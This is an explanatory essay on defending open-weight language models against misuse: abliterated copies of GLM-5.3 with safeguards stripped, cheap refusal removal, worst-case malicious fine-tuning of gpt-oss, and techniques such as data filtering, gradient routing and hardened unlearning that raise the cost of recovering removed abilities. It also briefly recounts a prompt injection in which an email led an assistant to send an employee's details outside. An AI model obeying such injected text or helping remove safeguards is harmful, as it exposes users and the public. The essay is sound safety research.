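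Hugging Face's rules prohibit models designed to gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October it removed a version of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, that was described in its name as abliterated for offensive cyber use. Stokel-Walker found that another abliterated GLM-5.3 from the same uploader was still on the site a month later, and that the uploader claimed this version refused only 7.5% of harmful requests.

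GLM-5.3 is a more serious case than most because it can reportedly build complete cyberattacks on its own (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). In a test that asked for working exploits of known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, it succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release, succeeded in 56, according to figures in *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026).

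Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of Fasano and colleagues' simulated tests, and none worked against Claude with its safeguards on. The researchers work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and benefits from the comparison. Still, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also found GLM-5.3 highly capable at cyber tasks, and anyone can download the model and repeat the tests.

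### Testing the model that a misuser would make

A developer who can't correct a mistake after release has to look for it beforehand. Testing how often a model refuses harmful requests is not enough, because the tests examine the released version and a misuser may run a modified one. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI therefore tried to make the most dangerous version that a capable attacker could produce, as *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes.

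OpenAI assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, data on the harmful subject and perhaps several million dollars for computing, but who could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Its researchers rewarded the larger gpt-oss model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. The model's scores on general science questions stayed about the same. They then trained it further in biology, with a web browser and data from experts, and in cybersecurity, with hacking exercises.

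The difference was greatest on a set of written questions about biological threats. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, so testing only that version would not have shown whether it could answer correctly. After the training, it scored above the human expert baseline.

OpenAI compared the retrained model with others to judge how much danger releasing gpt-oss would add. The retrained model did slightly better than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and worse on the rest. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1, then one of the best open models. It also fell short of o3 in cybersecurity. OpenAI hadn't retrained the other open models in the same way, so it probably overstated the danger gpt-oss would add. OpenAI says the results contributed to its decision to release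 gpt-oss.

This is a much better test than counting refusals, but it can only approximate the worst case. It covers the training methods that OpenAI had in 2025, and people will be able to apply later methods to the same weights for years. If every developer compares its new model with existing ones, each release may add only a little to what is already public, while the total keeps rising.

Z.ai published GLM-5.3's scores on two hacking tests and held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A delay gives defenders time to fix some flaws in their software before attackers get the model, but it doesn't make the release any easier to correct afterwards.

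### What reversal costs

Someone who accepts this evidence might still argue that reversing an edit takes skill, money and data, and that many people who would misuse a model lack at least one of them. A safeguard can be worthwhile even if a determined expert can defeat it. Proud and Fram aim only to make recovery as expensive as possible.

Removing a model's refusals is already cheap. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that removing a model's safeguards used to require a senior data scientist, but now a $400 laptop is enough. Heretic needs two lines of instructions and can finish in a few minutes. Those figures must refer to small models, and Schwartz's company sells protection against such threats. The price isn't prohibitive for a very large model either. Vonk puts it at about $1,200 for GLM-5.3, which has 320 billion weights.

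Adding abilities is far more expensive. OpenAI's attacker needed several million dollars, a system for large-scale reinforcement learning and specialist data. OpenAI notes that assembling some of that data probably takes more expertise than a novice has. That cost would rule out most individuals and small groups, but not governments or wealthy criminal organisations.

The best argument for trying these edits is that if one truly removed an ability, attackers would need far more resources to restore it. The edits tested so far haven't achieved this. Eight examples were enough to undo the Perl edits, and almost any programmer could write those in an afternoon.

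Cost is also less of a deterrent when one person can remove a model's safeguards and share the result with everyone. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but told Stokel-Walker that this is a long way from offering the edited model to everyone without restriction. Some companies sell access to such models. 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026) reports that a start-up called Abliteration offers a version of GLM-5.3 without its built-in refusals, for work such as offensive cybersecurity. Its customers don't need the skill to edit a model or a machine that can run one. The company says its models won't write about self-harm or child sexual abuse.

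Sharing may be less common for the most dangerous abilities. Many people want a model that never refuses, so someone will always make one and upload it. Very few want help with a biological weapon, and a person who had restored that ability would have reasons not to advertise it. Each attacker might then have to do all the work of recovery alone, but that work would still have to be much harder than it is now. According to Hossain and colleagues, a review of the field by Casper and colleagues found that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but that the best defences lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them.

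## Removal during training and other ways to raise the cost of recovery

Eight example programs restored at least half of the Perl skill that Proud and Fram had removed from Qwen3-8B. To know how much of the skill the edit had really removed, we would also need to know how many examples a model that had never seen Perl would need. Dividing the first number by the second gives a measure that works for any ability:

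recovery cost ratio = training needed to regain the ability ÷ training a model that never had it needs to reach the same level

A ratio near 0 means the ability was suppressed, because most of it is still in the weights. The ratio is 1 when the ability has been erased and the attacker gains nothing from the model having once had it.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and removed biology in several ways. They then fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on all the articles. Each fine-tuning step used 260,000 tokens of biology.

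| How they removed biology | Steps to recover | Biology tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, after training | 50 | 13 million | 50 / 350 = 0.14 |
| Left out biology articles | 325 | 85 million | 325 / 350 = 0.93 |
| Also left out medicine, chemistry and the environment | 350 | 92 million | 1 (the comparison) |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million | 350 / 350 = 1 |

The model with the strictest filter is the comparison because it is the closest to one that never learned biology, although other Wikipedia articles mention some biology. RMU left the attacker with only a seventh as much work as that filter did.

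The ratio depends on the level of ability the attacker wants to reach. For the first 150 steps, the model with selective gradient masking (explained below) recovered more slowly than the strictly filtered one, so a lower target would have given the masked model a ratio above 1. The ratio also doesn't show how long recovery takes in absolute terms. If a model that never had an ability can learn it in an hour, an attacker can restore a perfectly erased ability in an hour.

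### Leaving the text out

A developer can get a ratio close to 1 by never teaching the model the unwanted material. In *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute tried this with biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon.

They first had a language model list key terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 documents on risky biology. A program then searched the training data and kept the roughly 92% of documents that contained fewer than two of the terms. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, selected which of the remaining documents to remove. Running it took less than 1% as much compute as training the model.

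EleutherAI trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. The stricter filter did not use the classifier and removed every document the search had flagged, which was about 8% of the pretraining data and 9% of the more specialised text in the last phase. The looser filter differed only in the last phase, where it used the classifier and kept about half of the flagged documents.

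On the standard multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing scores 25%. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a separate test that hid the options and compared the probability the model assigned to each answer, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. On multiple-choice questions, the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model, but circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's activations on unwanted text, lowered scores further.

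The advantage of filtering appeared when the researchers attacked the models by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the removed subject. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but taught the filtered models nothing about the subject. The researchers saw no decline in the filtered models' performance on common-sense reasoning, reading comprehension or exam questions outside biology.

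A filtered model has a recovery ratio of about 1 by design, apart from anything the filter missed, so the useful measure is the absolute cost of recovery. Each attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour. EleutherAI concedes that anyone able to run a hundred training steps could run thousands more, and expects good training data to be harder to get. The benchmark that supplied its attack data and test questions had cost more than $200,000 to create. Truly dangerous material might be harder to collect, but nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need.

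### Filtering single tokens

Removing whole documents wastes harmless text and can miss a dangerous sentence in an otherwise harmless page. Models can learn from such short passages. For example, GPT-2's developers trained it on English documents, but it picked up basic French from the occasional French phrases in them.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove a model's medical knowledge while keeping its knowledge of biology, using a classifier that labels individual tokens. In one version, the model still read the medical tokens but wasn't trained to predict them. In the other, they replaced each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never saw the original.

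The trained models had 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. The largest model trained with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the compute. For whole-document filtering, the fraction was about a 30th. Both gaps widened as the models grew. On two sets of medical exam questions, the largest filtered models scored around chance.

These factors measure how much medicine a model failed to learn, not how much training it would need to catch up. In a separate fine-tuning attack, Rathi and Radford found that filtering was ten times as robust as a leading unlearning method. Because this result is relative to unlearning, it doesn't give a recovery ratio either.

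### What the prompt can supply

A model can use information in its prompt even if it never learned that information in training. EleutherAI tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. A layperson would find the questions hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models answered well when the abstract was in the prompt.

Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstracts. Combining it with filtering protected against fine-tuning and against supplied abstracts when each attack was used alone, but every defence failed when the researchers used both attacks together.

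This limits what removal can do against prompt injection. Even if a model's weights lack some content and retraining is expensive, as steps 4 and 5 of the argument for deletion require, the model can still write out that content after reading it in an attacker's email or web page. In the attack on ChatGPT described earlier, the email named the outside address that was to receive an employee's details, so the assistant didn't need to have learned the address in training. It needed only to read, look things up and send data, which an operator wants an email assistant to be able to do.

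Supplying a model with text is less useful to someone who wants expert help because, as EleutherAI points out, a person who can find the right paper can read it without the model. The abstracts were also easy to use, so the test measured reading comprehension more than the ability to carry out a laboratory procedure. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search for technical information better than novices do, and that a model ignorant of a subject may also search less well. They know of no direct test of this in large models.

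### The science that goes missing

Filters remove a lot of harmless material. According to Shilov and colleagues, when EleutherAI's classifier catches 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. Filtering can also make the model worse on subjects that stay in the training data. In the Wikipedia experiment, leaving out only the biology articles made the model worse at predicting articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, even though it had trained on those.

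Defenders of filtering can reply that better classifiers would reduce this damage. EleutherAI deliberately removed too much and still found no loss outside biology. In Rathi and Radford's models with 521 million weights, filtering tokens preserved more biology knowledge than filtering documents did for the same loss of medical knowledge. They saw no noticeable drop on biology exam questions in their largest models.

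Rathi and Radford found that, for medicine, models trained on token-filtered data responded better to refusal training than models trained on unfiltered data. This suggests that a model can learn to recognise requests it should refuse even when it knows little about the subject.

The results suggest that a developer can protect neighbouring subjects fairly well, but people with harmless uses for the removed subject still lose it. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models answered common health questions correctly about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. Removing virology would similarly deprive vaccine researchers as well as people who want to make a weapon. This loss is easiest to justify for a narrow subject with few harmless uses, such as ways of making a particular pathogen more dangerous. But Casper and colleagues interpret the evidence so far as showing that filtering works better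 for whole scientific fields than for niche topics.

### Skills built from general ability

Filtering training data should work best when a model can learn the targeted knowledge or behaviour only from a small, recognisable set of documents. EleutherAI proposes this to explain why filtering has worked for hazardous biology but not for toxic language. Toxicity and willingness to help with harmful requests are tendencies that don't require precise knowledge, and models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into producing it than models trained on unfiltered data.

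Programming skills are harder to remove because a model learns them from enormous amounts of ordinary code. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried to remove skill in Lisp, a fairly rare programming language, while keeping more common languages. Both filtering and their own method, described below, made models much worse at predicting Lisp code. This is encouraging, but Lisp looks unlike most other languages, and predicting code is a weaker test than writing programs that run.

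Hacking overlaps much more with harmless work. A developer could remove every published account of how to exploit a software flaw, but the model would still learn about memory, files and networks from the remaining code. A model that can find a flaw to fix it can already do part of an attacker's work. Roland and colleagues also tried to remove cybersecurity knowledge, which their models had learned from research papers. They measured how well the models predicted such papers, so it is unclear whether a strong programming model could still break into a computer after the same treatment. Casper and colleagues list separating offensive hacking from defensive security as an open problem.

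Casper and colleagues report that an implementation of filtering in gpt-oss, a large model, was ineffective. They add that developers publish too little about their filters to allow precise comparisons.

### Weights set aside for one subject

Attempts to find the weights that hold knowledge of a subject in a trained model have mostly failed. An alternative is to decide before training where the model will store that knowledge.

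In normal training, every piece of text adjusts every weight according to that weight's gradient. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) multiplies some of these gradients by zero. If a biology article would have changed one weight by 0.02 and another by 0.03, multiplying their gradients by a mask of (1, 0) keeps the first change and cancels the second. The developer later deletes the weights that biology text could change.

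They tested removal on a 28-million-weight model trained on simple children's stories. They added neurons to some layers, steered what the model learned from stories about trees and forests into those neurons, and deleted the neurons after training. Then they briefly trained the model on the other stories to repair the damage. They also tried the method on a 700-million-weight model.

If a developer can label every such story, leaving them out is simpler, but gradient routing can also capture text that nobody labelled. In another experiment, Cloud and colleagues steered what a model learned about predicting the token " California" into a single position of its running list of numbers. That position also became associated with " Oregon", " Colorado" and " Texas", although the researchers had not treated those tokens specially. When they labelled only some of the forest stories, gradient routing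 beat every other method they tried, including filtering.

Shilov and colleagues refined this idea with selective gradient masking. In each layer of the Wikipedia model, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units for biology. They then trained the model differently on each of three groups of text.

| Text | Are the reserved weights on? | What the text can change |
|---|---|---|
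| Labelled as biology | Yes | Only the reserved weights |
| Unlabelled | Yes | All weights |
| Labelled as something else | No, set to zero | Only the other weights |

The last group trains the model to work without the reserved weights, which the developer sets to zero when training ends. Unlabelled biology could leak into the rest of the model through the middle group.

To measure the leak, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million weights on stories in English and Spanish, aiming to remove its Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leak was 0.7%. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it. Leakage also fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million weights, although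 even the largest is tiny by current standards.

Selective gradient masking slowed the learning of general knowledge by 5 to 6% in the Wikipedia experiment. This makes the recovery ratio of 1 harder to interpret, because a model that is slightly worse at everything may also relearn biology more slowly. When Shilov and colleagues compared the masked model with filtered models of equal general quality, its recovery eventually matched that of the model with the looser filter, which is still far better than RMU. They also caution that biology made up a larger share of the data than dangerous material normally would, and that they measured only how well the models predicted text.

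Roland and colleagues extended the approach to models with up to 5 billion weights. They gave each of four sensitive subjects (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp) its own small module. After they switched a module off, the model resisted fine-tuning on that subject about as well as a filtered model did. Their attack used only about half a million tokens, a 600th as many as EleutherAI's attack. They expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some ability even from filtered models.

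The modules were designed for companies that serve different customers with one model, but they would also suit an open release. The developer could publish the weights without the virology module and run the complete model on its own computers for vetted researchers. This would preserve some of the useful science that filtering loses, but it would also give people a reason to steal the missing module.

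Training can also direct unwanted behaviour to removable weights. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the idea to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. It uses models of up to 8 billion weights with two sets of add-on weights, one of them removable. When a detector finds an example of unintended behaviour, training changes only the removable set, and doubles that change to keep the total change to the model about the same. This work is closer to the problem of removing harmful tendencies, for which filtering documents has worked poorly.

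### Copying a model without its hidden abilities

Developers have to use gradient routing from the start of training. If a developer discovers a dangerous ability in a finished model, it can try to transfer the model's other abilities to a new one.

In Lee and colleagues' experiment on English and Korean, a model that had once known Korean relearned it quickly, but an imitator that started from random weights had no such advantage. Lee and colleagues turn this finding into a removal method. The developer first suppresses the ability with ordinary unlearning, then trains a fresh model to reproduce the unlearned model's output probabilities, a process called distillation. Abilities that the first model no longer shows are not passed directly to the second.

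In tests with models of 100 million weights, the fresh models relearned Korean, or multiplication and division, much more slowly than the unlearned models they had copied. Some relearned almost as slowly as the comparison model that had never seen the material. The results depended on how well the initial unlearning had worked. In arithmetic, the model unlearned with RMU had 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, and its copy resisted relearning less than the copy of a model that had kept 80%.

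Distilling into a fresh model means training from scratch, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old weights only partly:

new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × β × random number

Here α (alpha) sets how much of the old model to discard, and β (beta) how much noise to add. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, an old weight of 0.8 and a random number of 0.5 give a new weight of 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.35. Distillation then repairs the damaged model. Larger values of α slowed relearning but lengthened the repair. At the strongest settings, the models resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80% of the compute needed for that retraining. The method needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

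That saving is modest for a large model. If the same share applied to the larger gpt-oss model, the repair would take 1.3 to 1.7 million chip-hours. Lee and colleagues tried a version that needs less compute on Gemma 2 2B, shrinking every weight by a quarter and repairing the model with text equal to 0.015% of its original training data. This slowed the relearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge but lowered the score on a general exam by 4.88%, a trade-off similar to that of other methods. They attribute this to the short repair. The method best suits developers who already plan to distil a large model into a smaller one, since they would only have to add the unlearning step.

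### Hardening an edit after training

A much cheaper option is to design unlearning so that retraining reverses less of it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* starts from the observation that a model's activations on a subject vary a lot in a few directions and only slightly in many others. Ordinary unlearning mostly moves them in the directions with large variation. Many texts share those directions, so retraining on a few related texts moves the activations back. The paper derives an approximate rule for the share of the change that retraining reverses in each direction:

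share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c × σ² × T)

σ² is the variance of the activations in that direction, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. Take one direction with a variance of 1 and another with a variance of 0.01. After enough steps for c × T to reach 3, retraining has reversed 95% of the change in the first direction but only 3% in the second.

The paper's method, minor component unlearning (MCU), subtracts the high-variance directions before it calculates how to change the model, so most of the change happens in the remaining directions. The experiments applied Deeb and Roger's relearning test to Llama 3.1 8B. This test retrains a model on some of the removed facts and measures its accuracy on the rest. The table shows accuracy on four-option questions, where guessing scores 25%.

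| Subject | Original model | RMU, after retraining | Strongest earlier method, after retraining | With MCU added, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 57.6% | 54.6% | 37.2% | 31.6% |
| Biology | 64.0% | 49.8% | 29.7% | 26.4% |
| Years of events | 68.4% | 64.3% | 39.4% | 30.9% |

Most of the improvement comes from the "strongest earlier method", which pushes the outputs of the feed-forward parts away from their original values and filters common directions out of each update. Adding MCU to RMU alone lowered the cybersecurity score only from 54.6% to 53.9%. Still, the combined method left little knowledge for this attack to recover, and its scores on a general exam stayed within 1.3 points of the original model's 65.1%.

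These results are much better than those of the unlearning methods in the previous section. The paper acknowledges that it focused on relearning and didn't test whether jailbreaks or storing the weights with fewer bits would bring the knowledge back. Its mathematical argument also relies on a simplified, linear model of training. Without a comparison model that never learned the subjects, nobody can calculate a recovery ratio, however close to chance the scores are.

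### What the attacker has to pay

According to Casper and colleagues, hardening methods that survive several rounds of fine-tuning tend to damage general knowledge and fluency. They suggest running such methods for longer or during pretraining, but think there may be a basic limit to what post-training changes can remove.

Resisting more training steps may not deter many people. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Most individuals could also afford EleutherAI's longer attack, at roughly $100 by the estimate above. So the protection has to come mainly from the examples and expertise an attacker needs, and Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of an obstacle those are. Anyone can download millions of examples of a programming language, but an attacker who wants to restore knowledge of an unpublished laboratory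 technique might first have to find someone who knows it.
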